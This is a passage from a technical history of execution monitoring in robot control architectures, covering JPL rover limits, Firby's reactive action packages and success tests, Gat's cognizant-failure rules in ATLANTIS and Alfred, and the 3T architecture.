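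The limits can reveal that something is wrong without identifying the cause, so the monitoring planner also uses rules about terrain to predict specific problems. For example, a large area without rocks might be a dust pit, so the planner can add checks on the suspension there. It can also combine several readings into a "virtual sensor", a mathematical function designed to detect a particular problem.

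Gat, Firby and Miller describe a system still under development and report no trials, so the table above is a worked example, not a record of a drive. In their 1990 paper, Gat, Slack and colleagues report experiments on paths roughly 20 metres long. The robot could detect obstacles that were not in its plan, back away from them and mark the area as impassable on its internal map.

### False alarms and missed failures

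If the permitted range is too narrow, the monitor reports failures when the robot is working normally, and if it is too wide, the monitor misses real failures. With the same sensor and the same prediction, reducing one kind of error increases the other.

Suppose the kitchen robot's gripper should stop at a width of 45 millimetres when it closes on an egg. Readings from good grasps follow a bell curve around that value, with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre. In bad grasps, the gripper closes on the narrow end of the egg, and the readings centre on 41 millimetres with the same spread.

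| Permitted width | False alarms per good grasp | Bad grasps missed | Chance of a false alarm in 20 good grasps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 to 47 mm | 4.6% | 2.3% | 61% |
| 42 to 48 mm | 0.3% | 16% | 5% |

The last column is calculated as if the errors were independent. A false-alarm rate that seems low for one step can still interrupt most long tasks, so a robot with many checks needs each one to be very reliable. The best range also depends on the consequences of each error. A false alarm might force the rover to do a new survey and plan a new route, while a missed dust pit could end its mission. That justifies tighter limits on the suspension than on the heading.

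The rover example has both problems. Between 2 and 4 metres, the heading may vary by only 10 degrees, so a rock that briefly knocked the rover off course could end the drive. Between 4 and 6 metres, the rover has to turn, and the allowed range widens to 60 degrees. A rover that kept a heading of −45 degrees instead of turning would stay within the limits until the 6-metre mark. Gat, Firby and Miller recognised this weakness at turns. Their solution was a virtual sensor that compares the change in heading with the distance travelled, so that the monitor can check the turn as it happens.

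Small errors can also add up without any reading leaving its range. If the rover is meant to drive straight for the last 4 metres but its heading is 19 degrees off, it ends up about 1.3 metres to one side, even though its heading and distance travelled are both within their limits. To catch such errors, the planner can schedule a rangefinder reading of a landmark, such as the outcrop, just before the rover enters the gap between the rocks.

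PREMON's designers wanted to reduce false alarms by changing the range of normal readings with the context. Normal temperatures in the vacuum chamber depended on the environment the operators were creating, so a single fixed range caused false alarms when the chamber changed modes. A range for each mode could be narrower, but a person or program had to predict the normal readings for every mode.

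Those predictions depend on an accurate model. If the rover's survey misses a gentle slope, the tilt reading may leave its predicted range on safe ground. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the survey shows a slope where the ground is level, the simulator will predict a tilt, and a rover sinking on one side may match the prediction. The simulator allows for uncertainty in the terrain data by widening the ranges, so the checks can be loosest where the terrain data is least certain.

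More sensing would help, but it takes time and computing power. The rover's monitoring program slowed down as the number of limits grew, so the planner tried to cover the sensors with as few limits as possible. A wheel encoder is always available, but a camera has to point in the right direction, its images take time to process, and the scientists may want it for something else. Checking many landmarks could require pauses in the drive.

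Once the rover was moving, the monitoring program had only the limits and their reflexes. It had no description of the drive's goal, so it could not determine whether an out-of-range reading threatened that goal. Any violation ended the route, even if the rover could still have reached its destination.

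## Reactive action packages and the success test, 1987 to 1992

James Firby, a doctoral student at Yale, designed a system that kept each goal together with the check for whether it had been met, unlike the monitoring program for JPL's rover. In *An Investigation into Reactive Planning in Complex Domains*, Firby (1987) called the system's basic unit a reactive action package, or RAP. Each RAP pursues one goal and competes with other RAPs for control of the robot. It includes a success test, a condition that must hold before the system counts the task as done.

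Firby aimed to handle monitoring and replanning with one representation and one control structure. Other researchers also treated checking the results of actions as part of acting sensibly. Kaelbling (1987), in *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems*, argued that a robot is not reactive if it follows a plan without verifying that its operations have their intended effects.

### What a package contains

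Firby argued that a planner can't maintain a complete, detailed model of the situations a robot will meet, so it can't choose all the sensing and control actions in advance. The planner should therefore produce a sketchy plan, a list of tasks, and leave most of the detail until the robot is carrying them out.

He summarised the design in a panel paper, *Execution-time Response* (Hammond, Agre and colleagues, 1990). Each task has a satisfaction test (his name there for the success test), a window of activity during which the task is active, and a set of methods. Each method has a list of steps and a context, which is the condition under which the method applies. A step can be a primitive action, which the robot carries out directly, or another task with a package of its own.

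For the kitchen robot, a package for lighting the burner might have "there is a flame" as its success test. One method would use the igniter, with the context that the igniter is dry, and another would use a match, with the context that matches are within reach. The planner only has to specify a lit burner. The robot can choose between the igniter and a match once it is at the stove, when it has better information about both.

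### The interpreter's loop

The program that runs the packages is called the interpreter. It keeps an agenda of tasks and works through them like this:

1. Take a task from the agenda.
2. Run its success test. If the test is true, the task needs no action.
3. If the test is false, choose a method whose context fits what the system currently has on record.
4. Run the steps of that method.
5. Run the success test again. If it is still false, choose a method again.

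The test in step 5 serves as the monitor, so there is no separate one. A second pass with the same method is a retry, and a second pass with a different method is a change of approach. A failed task is in the same condition as an untried one, because the success test is false for both. The programmer still has to write the alternative methods, but not a separate handler for each way a step might go wrong. Firby claimed in the panel paper that "the need for separate replanning on failure disappears".

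The RAP interpreter counts a task as complete only when its success test is true. Unlike the step counter that Gat criticised, it does not treat finishing a method as success, because reaching the end of the last step shows only that the robot has run out of commands. A task can also succeed before its method runs. If somebody else lights the burner first, the success test is true and the interpreter does not use the igniter. PLANEX could skip steps in a similar way, but it tested the kernels of one whole plan, while the RAP interpreter tests each task, including the smaller tasks inside a method.

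The success test continues to apply after a method ends, for as long as the task's window of activity is open. According to Firby, the system can execute a task as often as necessary to keep it satisfied while it is active. Suppose "the pot is on the burner" is a task whose window lasts until the egg is cooked. If someone moves the pot and the robot detects this, the test becomes false again and the interpreter runs a method to put the pot back. The interpreter will turn off a burner left on after breakfast only if "the burner is off" is also a task, with a window that opens once the cooking is over.

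Some researchers of reactive plans counted completion as success. In *Transformational Planning of Reactive Behavior*, McDermott (1992) considered describing a robot's job as a state of affairs to bring about, but chose to define it as a program. The robot succeeded if the program finished normally and failed if the program explicitly failed. The program then has to include checks wherever they are needed. This definition suits jobs whose goal is awkward to state as a condition, which a success test requires.

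Firby's *An Architecture for A Synthetic Vacuum Cleaner* describes a simple machine that covers a carpet by a random walk or a slow spiral. It might repeat the procedure a few times in case moving obstacles had made it miss a patch. This machine stores very little information and has nothing on which to base a test for a clean carpet. A more elaborate one would build a map, mark the regions it had finished, and use the map to tell when it was done. A success test for this task therefore depends on a memory of what has been cleaned, and is only as reliable as that memory.

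### Opening a door

Elsaesser and Slack (1994), in *Integrating Delibrative Planning in a Robot Architecture*, published a complete package for opening a door. They worked at MITRE, a research organisation, and used Firby's system as the middle layer of a three-layer design. The success test is that the current door is not closed. The package has two methods:

| | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
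| Context | The door is locked | The door is not locked |
| Steps | Grasp the sledgehammer, then pound the door | Grasp the handle, turn the knob, then pull the door open |
| Explicit wait | Until the door is not closed | None |

Suppose the door is unlocked but has swollen in its frame. The interpreter runs the success test, which is false, and chooses the second method. The robot grasps the handle, turns the knob and pulls. The door stays shut, but the method still runs to its end because none of its three lines checks whether the door has moved. Only the package's success test can catch the failure. If the door is still recorded as closed, the test is false and the task remains unfinished.

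The first method has its own check, a wait statement, which Firby proposed in his 1993 revision of the system. The robot pounds the door until it is no longer closed. But the wait has no time limit, so if the door is made of steel, the method never ends and the interpreter never returns to the success test or chooses another method. A time limit would fix this, and the programmer would have to choose its length.

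The context of each method can also be wrong. If the system has recorded a locked door as unlocked, the robot turns the knob and pulls, and the success test correctly fails. The interpreter then needs new information to choose differently, but neither method tests the lock. Unless one of the primitive actions corrects the record, the second method's context still fits and the first method's does not.

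In their text, Elsaesser and Slack describe a fuller routine, in which the robot pulls the door, pushes if pulling fails, and then considers another route. The printed package has no method for pushing. If the door opened away from the robot, the success test would correctly detect every failure, but the package would contain no better method.

The success test also ignores damage done while achieving the task's intended effect, unless the programmer adds a condition about it. For example, if a robot has to open a door and smashes it with a sledgehammer, the task counts as a success because the door is no longer closed.

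### What the success test reads

The success test consults the RAP memory, the system's world model. According to Firby's *Interfacing the RAP System to Real-Time Control* (1993), only the handlers in the first version, the code that dealt with primitive actions and sensors, could change this memory, so the packages and the interpreter never did.

This works reasonably well if a primitive action has one well-defined goal and can detect whether it has reached it. Many actions do not meet these conditions. To grasp a cup, for example, a robot might wrap its hand around the cup, pinch the rim or take the handle. Firby pointed out that each grasp has its own hand shape, arm motion and signs of success. Touch sensors in the palm may confirm a wrap grasp, while a pinch may need sensors in the fingertips. The package that chose the grasp had this context, but in the first version it could not write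 to memory.

In the door example, suppose the handler for pulling records the door as open whenever the arm completes its motion. If the hand slips off the knob, the arm still completes its motion, and the success test passes with the door shut. The second run of the test adds nothing, because it only reads back the handler's assumption that the pull worked. As with Shakey's routine for blocking a doorway, the test would be an independent check only if it used an observation of the door.

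The interpreter runs the success test first, so an outdated record can make it skip a task that still needs doing. If memory lists a door as open but the door has since been closed, no method runs and the robot heads for a closed door. The opposite error is usually less harmful. If memory lists an open door as closed, the robot reaches for a handle that is not in the expected place and may discover the error.

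A programmer can guard against both mistakes by adding a step that looks at the door, which the open-door package lacks. Firby argues for such steps in his vacuum-cleaner paper because he thinks plans should include actions that gather information as well as actions that move the robot. Even with this step, Wilkins's "pixels to predicates" problem would remain. Hexmoor and Kortenkamp (1995), in *Issues on building software for hardware agents*, still found no principled method for the middle layer to solve it.

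The first version also checked only between primitive actions. It assumed that the robot carried out one primitive action at a time and that the interpreter could safely stop until the action was over. If a cup slipped halfway through a long arm movement, the interpreter could not respond until the movement ended, so any earlier response had to come from the primitive action itself.

In the 1990 panel paper, Reid Simmons of Carnegie Mellon University described another arrangement, his Task Control Architecture, in which a process could specify when to monitor a condition and how often to check it. He recommended basing the frequency on how likely the condition was, how urgent a response would be and how long the robot needed to react. His group was using the system on a prototype six-legged rover and on an indoor robot that collected cups from the laboratory floor. The robots had too few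 sensors and too little computing power to watch everything continuously, so somebody had to choose when and how often to check each condition. A success test is simpler because the check is tied to the task, but nobody sets the time between checks.

### The Procedural Reasoning System

Georgeff and Lansky's *Reactive Reasoning and Planning*, published in the same year as Firby's first paper, describes a similar system from SRI, the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS). Like Firby's system, PRS chose among stored procedures according to its current goals and recorded beliefs, but a new belief could also start a procedure unrelated to its current task. For example, a robot fetching a wrench on a space station could notice a warning light for a faulty jet, deal with that, and then go back for the wrench. A goal in PRS could also be to maintain a condition throughout a period, as well as to achieve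 one by the end of it.

### Trials in simulation and on robots

Much of the early work on reactive execution took place in simulation. Truckworld, a simulator built to test such theories, has a truck with two arms and two cargo bays that drives between locations and handles the objects it finds there. The truck has a limited set of sensors, and events such as rainstorms occur independently of its actions. Plans can go out of date in such a world, and a system such as Firby's has to cope with that. Truckworld is a weaker test of how well a system updates its memory from sensor data, because the programmer decides how the simulated sensors go wrong.

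According to Gat, Firby's 1989 thesis contained the earliest description of the three-layer architecture. Researchers briefly put that version on Robbie, a robot at JPL, but Gat found no record of the results. Georgeff and Lansky's group had already tested PRS on the robot Flakey, SRI's successor to Shakey, which navigated and handled malfunctions in an imagined space station.

RAPs later ran on several real robots, and Hexmoor and Kortenkamp called the system the most promising candidate for the middle layer. This is evidence that programmers found it useful, but it does not show how often a success test caught a failure or missed one. By 1994, Elsaesser and Slack had finished connecting RAPs to a robot's skills but had not yet begun testing the architecture with a planner on top. They hoped to learn, among other things, whether the sequencer alone would be enough for some tasks.

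### Repeating, and not looking ahead

The loop can go wrong when the door is swollen. The second method changes nothing, so the success test is still false, the method's context still fits, and the interpreter is likely to choose it again. Shakey's designers had encountered the same problem with their tables of tests and actions, and had limited the number of attempts.

The RAP system in Firby's vacuum-cleaner paper works on a task "tenaciously", trying different methods until it has accomplished the task or tried them all. The planner can then treat even a vague task as a primitive action, since the RAP system will either achieve it or fail predictably. This claim is more modest than the 1990 one about replanning. The interpreter can replace a failed method with another from its library, but once none are left, some other program or a person has to decide what to do.

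Stopping also requires each method to end, and the wait beside the sledgehammer might not. A list of methods also doesn't specify how many times to try each one. A second pull may free a swollen door, but a tenth probably won't. The success test gives the same result after every failed pull, so it can't show whether the door has begun to move.

The RAP system is also limited by its library. Elsaesser and Slack point out that it reports a failure if the library contains no solution for a task, because it does not search for new combinations of actions as a planner would. A programmer has to foresee the need for every method and context. Gat notes that both RAPs and PRS treat all possible outcomes of an action in the same way, without marking one as normal and the rest as failures. This makes it easy to add a response to a new outcome, but a programmer still has to anticipate that outcome.

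A success test also can't warn of a later failure. Elsaesser and Slack compare a purely reactive system to a driver who waits for the engine to sputter instead of checking the fuel before a long trip. Each task in a plan can pass its own test while using up something that a later task needs. The kitchen robot might use its last match to light the burner for warming milk. It would correctly pass the test for that flame, but have no match left for boiling the egg. Gat assigns the job of predicting such problems to the deliberator.

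McDermott, also at Yale, used a separate program to look ahead. His simulated robot started with a default reactive plan, so it could begin work at once. Meanwhile, a planner simulated the plan in several possible scenarios, looked for faults, and tried changes that might remove them. When it found a version it rated better, it swapped that version into the running controller.

He illustrated the method with two conflicting commands. The first tells the robot to carry a box to another location, on the condition that its hand must not become empty on the way. The second tells it to wait and then release whatever is in that hand. Without the planner, the robot may drop the box during the trip. A register linked to the hand's force sensor then changes, the drive is suspended, and a repair routine picks the box up again. When the planner is used, it simulates the run, detects the drop in advance,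 and reorders the commands so that the release comes before or after the trip.

The check during the trip tests a condition that must hold throughout the action, and a success test at the end would not cover it. The check still relied on the register matching the world, and McDermott left it to the plan to ensure that it did. In his preliminary results, all from a simulated grid of locations, the planner could often improve a plan in time for the improvement to be useful, and the controller could often cope when its plan suddenly changed.

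## Controllers that must detect their own failures, 1989 to 1998

A RAP's success test is only as reliable as the memory it reads, which in the first version of the system depended on what the primitive actions reported. In the 1990s, Gat and Firby therefore required the skills at the bottom of the architecture to detect when they had failed, though not to succeed every time.

A cognizant failure is one that the system can detect. In *Integrating Planning and Reacting in a Heterogeneous Asynchronous Architecture*, Gat (1992) credits the idea to Firby's 1989 thesis and calls it the fundamental design principle of the ATLANTIS sequencer. The sequencer can recover only from failures that some routine has detected, so Gat also required the controller to detect failures.

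### Four rules for the controller

Gat places four constraints on the code in the controller:

1. Each pass through a feedback loop must finish within a fixed time and use a fixed amount of memory. The time must be short enough for stable control.
2. A skill must fail cognizantly, which means detecting any failure to do its intended job.
3. A skill should avoid storing information from one pass to the next. Filters that clean up sensor readings are an exception. Anything else it stores must expire after a fixed time.
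4. Stored information must not make a skill's output jump. The output has to be a continuous function of whatever the skill stores.

The third rule limits the harm a wrong memory can do. Suppose the kitchen robot's driving skill stores the fact that the path ahead is clear, and somebody then steps into it. If the stored fact expires after half a second, the robot can act on the mistake for no longer than that.

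The fourth rule allows only the sequencer to change modes. If a skill could switch on its own from following a wall to searching for one, the sequencer might wait for the result of an activity the robot had already stopped.

The first rule restricts monitoring as well as movement. A check inside a skill can compare a reading with a limit or count missing readings, but it can't search for an explanation. A skill can therefore report that it has lost the wall, but it usually can't report the cause.

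The second and third rules can conflict, because many failures become apparent only over time. One missing sonar echo means little, but a long run of them may mean the wall has ended. To detect the run, a skill has to store something about earlier readings.

Gat designed a programming language, ALFA, to enforce these rules. It made the rules harder to break, but not impossible, and it hindered code that followed them. He later recommended using C or Lisp with "a little self-discipline".

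### Why detect failures instead of preventing them?

Gat's argument for the second rule is practical. No routine on a real robot works every time, and he found it much easier to write one that detects its failures than one that never fails. He had demonstrated this in *Robust low-computation sensor-driven control for task-directed navigation* (Gat, 1991) on a robot with crude sensors in an unmodified office. A scheduler combined unreliable individual behaviours into an overall behaviour that was more reliable than any of them.

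Detecting failures can be easier than preventing them because many causes produce the same symptom. A wall-following skill may fail because of a smooth wall, an open door or a loose cable. Each cause needs a separate remedy, but in all three cases the robot stops getting valid readings from the wall, so a single test can detect the failure. The same test would catch failures from causes the programmer had never considered, and the qualification problem makes such causes inevitable.

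A failure detector can also fail, since it relies on the same imperfect sensors as the controller. In 1992 Gat wrote that algorithms should "(almost) never fail to detect a failure". His later chapter leaves out the "almost", which makes the rule about as hard to satisfy as a rule against failing at all.

The difference matters because the sequencer retries only the failures that a skill reports. Suppose a skill fails on 30% of attempts and the sequencer allows up to three attempts. If each attempt is independent and there are no false alarms, the results depend on the share of failures that the skill detects:

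| Failures detected | Task succeeds | Task fails and the robot reports it | Task fails undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.3% | 2.7% | 0% |
| 90% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 82.1% | 0.3% | 17.6% |
| 0% | 70.0% | 0% | 30.0% |

For a failure rate p, a detection rate d and n attempts, the chance of an undetected failure is p(1 − d)(1 − (pd)ⁿ) / (1 − pd).

If the robot detects every failure, three attempts turn a poor skill into a fairly good one. If it detects only 90% of failures, 4% of tasks end with the robot carrying on as if it had succeeded. Allowing more attempts would not lower that figure, because the robot never retries a failure it has missed. The calculation also assumes that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first, which would be wrong for a swollen door that is likely to stick again, and even more so for an egg that broke when the robot dropped it.

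### Alfred's wall-follower

Gat's main example is Alfred, a cylindrical robot 12 inches across with a ring of twelve sonars. Its controller ran on a small onboard computer. A laptop on top of the robot ran the sequencer and the deliberator, and a serial cable connected the two machines.

To follow a wall, Alfred drove forward and steered to keep a side-facing sonar's reading steady. The simplest version of this loop is unstable. If the robot turns too far towards a smooth wall, the sonar pulse bounces away and the wall suddenly seems much farther off. The robot then turns even more sharply towards the wall and will hit it unless another routine intervenes. An open door or a side corridor has a similar effect.

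Gat's solution was to have the skill store the last known distance to the wall and reject any reading that was much longer. The skill also recorded the robot's heading and the distance travelled at each valid reading. When it rejected a reading, the robot turned back to the heading it had at the last valid one. If the robot then travelled more than two metres without a valid reading, it stopped.

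The limit serves as a test for failure and also determines when the stored heading expires, which helps reconcile the second and third rules. Because a wall-following robot keeps moving forward, a limit on distance is roughly equivalent to a limit on time.

The test does not identify the cause. Alfred could cross a normal doorway on its stored heading because the gap is less than two metres wide, but it would stop at a wider opening even with all its sonars working. Stopping is reasonable in either case, since the robot has no wall to follow, but the sequencer has to decide what to do next.

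The test can also miss a failure. The skill rejected readings that were much too long, but Gat describes no check for readings that were too short. If a row of boxes stood in front of the wall, their echoes could count as valid and the robot might follow the boxes.

### A collision response in the wrong layer

A safety routine ran in Alfred's controller all the time. It worked through these cases in order and acted on the first that applied:

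1. If the robot hit something while moving forward, it backed up slowly for a few seconds.
2. If it hit something while moving backward, it stopped for a few seconds.
3. If there was an obstacle close in front, it stopped.
4. If there was an obstacle farther ahead, it slowed down.
5. Otherwise, it gradually sped up to a maximum.

The robot slowed as soon as a single reading showed an obstacle, but it sped up again only after a series of clear readings. Smooth surfaces often made obstacles disappear from the sonar for a moment, and this rule kept the robot from returning to full speed after a few missing echoes. The drawback was that false alarms made the trip slower.

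By Gat's own rules, the collision responses belonged in the sequencer, but he put them in the controller because the robot had to relieve the stress on its drive quickly. Stopping would not have relieved the stress, because the motor's control circuit would have acted to hold the speed at zero.

The stored record of the collision did not itself break the rules, because it expired after a few seconds. Gat cites the case as an example of blurring the lines between layers "to accommodate reality".

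The wandering routine was also in the wrong layer, for a less compelling reason. When an obstacle was directly ahead, the controller had no information for choosing which way to turn, so it was supposed to leave the choice to the sequencer. But Gat wrote the wandering routine, which made this choice, in ALFA. It turned the robot one way and then the other, through gradually larger angles, until the robot could move forward. Gat acknowledges that the routine belonged in the sequencer because its stored information caused abrupt changes in behaviour.

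### What each layer remembers

Gat traces several of the older designs' faults to stored information, such as a plan or a step counter, that no longer matches the world. In *On the Role of Stored Internal State* (1993), Gat argues that the underlying cause is the predictions this information implies. Even when a robot stores only the fact that a pot is on the left burner, it is implicitly predicting that the pot will still be there when it reaches for it.

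Gat's remedy is to store only information about predictable aspects of the world, which usually means keeping it abstract. The robot might store that the pot is on the stove, but should use its sensors to find the handle. Stored information can then guide the robot's actions, while current sensor data controls them directly. Gat adds that the robot still needs a way to detect failures and recover from them.

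He also uses this reasoning to justify having three layers. Algorithms that store nothing go in the controller, those that store a record of the past go in the sequencer, and those that make predictions about the future go in the deliberator. He does not give a rule for placing checks, but this division implies that a check belongs in a layer that has the information it needs. The table's example for the deliberator comes from a simulated rover that collected rocks.

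| Layer | Information it stores | A check on one of Gat's robots | A similar check in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | None, or readings that soon expire | Have valid readings from the wall stopped? | Is there a flame now? |
| Sequencer | What the robot has done and found | Has this surface continued for two metres? | Is the pot still where the robot put it? |
| Deliberator | Predictions | Is there enough fuel to fetch the red rocks and return? | Will the gas last until the egg is cooked? |

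Alfred's search for a wall shows why a skill's own check is not always enough. The wall-finding skill turned the robot towards its nearest sonar echo and drove forward until an obstacle made it stop. This reliably left the robot facing the nearest object, which met the skill's own criterion for success. But the task required a wall, and the nearest object might be a box, which could produce the same sonar readings as a wall from a single position.

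The sequencer could tell a wall from a box because it had a record of what happened as the robot moved. It tested the result further with new sensor readings by trying to follow the supposed wall for two metres, because a box would normally end before that.

The division by memory has exceptions. After confirming a wall, Alfred followed it and recorded each turn. The deliberator compared the sequence of turns with a map of the maze until the sequence fitted only one place. This check concerned the past, so the memory rule would put it in the sequencer, but it required a search, and Gat reserves searches for the deliberator. Even a unique match could be wrong, because if the robot had missed a corner, the recorded turns might have fitted a different wall.

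The controller's checks also involve predictions. The two-metre limit expresses an expectation that the wall will reappear soon. The programmer made this prediction in advance, so the controller did not have to generate it, and the skill only had to compare a distance with a fixed number.

### Reporting failures in ATLANTIS

In ATLANTIS, the sequencer starts the deliberator's computations and can stop them before they finish. The deliberator puts its results in a database, and the sequencer uses them as advice. The controller reports a skill's progress on special channels, which the sequencer examines. If a task has failed, the sequencer tries another method without needing the deliberator's approval or a new plan.

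Gat contrasts this with SSS, Jonathan Connell's architecture, which put its symbolic planning layer inside the control loop. A slow computation in that layer could delay the response to a problem, so SSS needed a table of contingencies to bypass it. ATLANTIS could run without its deliberator, although the robot would then act without a planner's advice.

Gat tested ATLANTIS on Robbie, JPL's large outdoor rover, in a drive of about 40 metres with three goals and no map. Robbie had planned to visit the goals in the order B, A, C. On the way to A, its cameras detected new obstacles, and the deliberator advised the sequencer to go to C first. The program could change its plan because the sequencer had kept the vision and planning computations running during the drive.

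A simulated Robbie had longer and harder tasks, collecting rocks, photographing moving "martians" and returning to base for fuel. Gat made the simulated camera data about ten times sparser and noisier than the real robot's. In one run, after the robot had collected green and blue rocks, the planner calculated that the robot did not have enough fuel to fetch red ones and return safely, so the sequencer sent it to refuel. On the way, the robot met an obstacle that the vision system had missed and took a detour without involving the task planner.

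Handling such problems locally keeps the planner from having to deal with every small failure, but the deliberator may then lack information that matters to a later step. A detour uses fuel, for example, and several detours could make a plan unsafe even if the robot recovers from each one. The architecture allows the sequencer to start a new computation when local recoveries could affect the rest of the plan, but programmers must write the sequencer to do so.

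ATLANTIS also allowed an interrupted activity to run clean-up steps before it gave up control. Gat needed these steps to switch off the activity's modules and release resources such as the camera. In the kitchen, the programmer could use them to turn off the burner if something interrupted the boiling. Nobody would have to detect that the burner was on, but this would work only for activities with clean-up steps already written.

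### The 1993 contest and the missing measurements

Alfred entered two events at the 1993 mobile robot contest of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. In the first, robots had to escape from a furnished office and cross an area filled with boxes, and Alfred finished second. In the other, they had to work out their position in a maze, find a coffeepot and deliver it. According to Gat, only Alfred completed this task.

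Alfred had no sensor that could detect a coffeepot, so the organisers allowed it to receive a signal when it was near one. A software bug made that signal fail during the contest, and a person had to intervene. Carnegie Mellon University's robot, Xavier, came second in this event. Xavier worked out where it was, but then another software bug crashed its path planner and ended its run. Its architecture had exception-handling facilities, but the team had not had time to use them.

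The result is weak evidence for cognizant failure, because each robot had only a few runs and neither bug was the kind of failure that a skill's sensor check is meant to catch. The contest provides better evidence that the layers made programming easier. One person wrote all of Alfred's contest code in three days, on top of fewer than 200 lines for its basic behaviours.

In *Robot navigation by conditional sequencing*, Gat and Dorais (1994) reported more than ninety formal runs under varied conditions and concluded that a sequencer on top of simple behaviours could produce very robust navigation. The simulated rover ran for more than twenty hours, including one eight-hour run, and covered over thirty kilometres. These results measure the performance of the whole system.

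In his accounts of ATLANTIS and Alfred, Gat does not report what fraction of their own failures the skills detected. Measuring this would require an observer to record every failure and count how many the robot had reported. Robust navigation could result from good detection, but also from skills that rarely failed or from failures that did little harm. Without the fraction, a reader cannot tell which row of the table of retries applies to a particular robot.

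### Skills with no natural finish

Firby, by then at the University of Chicago, approached the same problem from the sequencer's side. A RAP method can start an action only after the previous one ends, but a feedback loop can run indefinitely. In *Symbolic Action, Behavioral Control and Active Vision*, Firby and Swain (1991) give the example of a robot going down a hallway while running three behaviours together: moving forward, avoiding obstacles and staying a constant distance from the right-hand wall. None of these behaviours includes a test for when the trip is over.

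The same movement can also serve different goals, such as travelling a set distance, reaching the end of the hallway or passing three doorways. Each goal needs its own monitoring behaviour, which uses information that the robot does not need for the movement itself.

Firby and Swain require a monitor for failure as well as one for success. Suppose the robot has to travel 10 feet down a hallway that is only 5 feet long. The obstacle-avoidance behaviour eventually stops it, but the distance monitor still reads less than 10 feet, so with no other test the robot would wait there forever. A failure monitor might signal that the robot has been stationary for 10 seconds. This would not detect a robot moving back and forth in front of the end wall, which would need a more complicated test for lack of progress.

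They concede that detecting every such case sounds demanding, but point out that a controller can always treat taking longer than expected as a default sign of trouble. But a time limit gives no warning of danger before the time is up.

### Closed skill groups

In his 1993 proposal for revising the RAP system, Firby organises skills into groups that work towards one goal. A group is closed if it always signals either success or failure. The RAP interpreter can then switch on the group, wait for a signal and go on with other tasks in the meantime. A useful group has to do three things:

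- **Achieve a well-defined goal.** It doesn't have to work in every situation, because the RAP system can choose another method.
- **Signal success and then maintain the result.** It must do so until the RAP system has had time to start the next group.
- **Signal trouble.** This includes being stuck, moving away from the goal and failing in a potentially dangerous way.

The RAP system can also monitor sensor readings, but it runs much more slowly than the skills and so can provide only "loose supervision". Firby therefore wants the groups of skills themselves to detect success, failure and inefficiency. He admits that designing useful closed groups is "currently a black art".

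He considers maintaining the result the hardest part. Suppose the kitchen robot drives to the stove at half a metre per second and the sequencer takes 0.2 seconds to respond to the arrival signal. If the driving skill keeps running, the robot will travel another 10 centimetres and may hit the stove. If the robot is holding an egg above the pot, switching off the gripping skill could make it drop the egg. The right way to wait depends on the result the robot has just achieved.

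Firby's notation did not solve this. When an action ended, its skills kept running unless the programmer had listed them to be switched off. That might preserve a grip, but it would also keep a driving skill running. In listing his reservations about the proposal, Firby wrote that a group of skills should be able to switch automatically to another group, such as a safe holding action, while the robot waited for its next instruction.

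One of Firby's examples is an action for locating a bar-code tag. It switches on three skills and waits for an event reporting the tag's position. The action succeeds if the event arrives, but fails with the result "tag not found" if a time limit expires first. Firby notes that programmers almost always used time limits to close a group of skills, and calls this the crudest way. The robot would record the same result whether the tag was missing or the search was slow.

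The proposal also distinguished some kinds of failure that the earlier loop had treated alike. A task could end because its time had run out, because no method applied, or because a higher-priority task needed the same skills. The last kind of failure is not evidence about whether the method would work, so it may make sense to try the same method later.

Another recorded kind of failure was the "futile loop". The programmer could limit how many times a task tried each method without success, so that the robot would not pull at a swollen door indefinitely. Like the counters in Shakey's action tables, the limit did not measure progress. Firby called it a hack that stood in for a better understanding of the situation.

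### Signals, memory and unexpected events

A signal from a skill can mean different things in different tasks. In his vacuum-cleaner paper, Firby gives the example of the signal "I cannot move forward". If the robot is crossing a room, it means an obstacle has blocked the way. If the robot is supposed to go to the end of a hallway, it can mean success. The skill has no record of why it is running, so only the task that started it has the context to interpret the signal.

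This is why Firby's revision allowed any RAP to update memory. A programmer could attach memory rules to a task, to run when it started, when it finished or when an event occurred. For example, when a robot starts approaching a tag, a rule deletes any record that it is at a doorway or a tag. If the task succeeds, another rule records that the robot is at the new tag. If it fails halfway, memory contains no record of the robot being at a doorway or a tag, which is safer than keeping the old one.

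The rules could still add false information. When the task of leaving a room succeeded, a rule looked up the doorway the robot had used and recorded the room on the other side as the robot's new location. Because the rule deduced this location from the map, a wrong success signal would make it record the wrong room, and later success tests would use that location as if it were correct.

The RAP system also had to switch on an event before the skills could report it, and it switched off an action's events when the action ended. Suppose the kitchen robot puts the pot on the burner, receives a success signal and goes to fetch an egg. If somebody then removes the pot, the events for the placing action are already off, so the robot would detect the change only if another task was monitoring the pot.

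Firby recognised that "truly unexpected events" would always go unnoticed unless they directly affected a current task. He thought the proper solution was a separate system for understanding the world. The RAP system would send it a record of each task's start, finish and result, and it would combine these records with all other available information to infer what was happening. It could then update memory even when no task was waiting for the information. Building such a system was a big job, so he proposed the memory rules for the time being. He listed them first among his reservations, however, and called that model of updating memory "incorrect".

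## The 3T architecture and effects named in every layer, 1994 to 1997

Firby wanted groups of skills that always signal success or failure. The 3T architecture passed such signals up to a planner. It combined a skill manager that ran the skills, the RAP interpreter as the sequencer, and a deliberator called the Adversarial Planner (AP), which MITRE had first developed for problems with an opponent. By 1995, Bonasso and colleagues had worked on the design for eight years and run all or part of it on more than half a dozen robots.

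The upper layers of 3T share a notation for effects. The planner's description of an action, the success test of a RAP and the entries in the RAP memory all express "the robot is at camera site 1" in the same form, so a program can match one against another. 3T did not need the extra translation language that Cypress needed to join Wilkins's planner SIPE to PRS, because Firby had designed RAPs to work with a planner.

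### From the plan to a sensor and back

The main example is a robot that repairs a space station. A human supervisor gives it a list of sites, and the planner turns the list into a partially ordered plan, in which some steps can happen in either order. At one site, the robot has to travel to the place where a camera belongs, attach itself there, unload a repaired camera and detach. Bonasso and colleagues follow the effect of the first step through the layers:

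1. The planner's description of the step includes the effect "the robot is at camera site 1".
2. The planner looks through the RAP library for a package whose success test matches that effect. It does this by unification, which fills in variables until two statements are identical. The match is a RAP for navigating.
3. The interpreter breaks this RAP down into smaller ones until it reaches skills. It switches these on, together with an event that watches for the end of the robot's docking arm to come within a set distance of the site.
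4. When the event occurs, the sequencer adds "the robot is at camera site 1" to the RAP memory.
5. The RAP's success test is now true, so the RAP ends.
6. The planner marks its task as complete and goes on to the attaching step.

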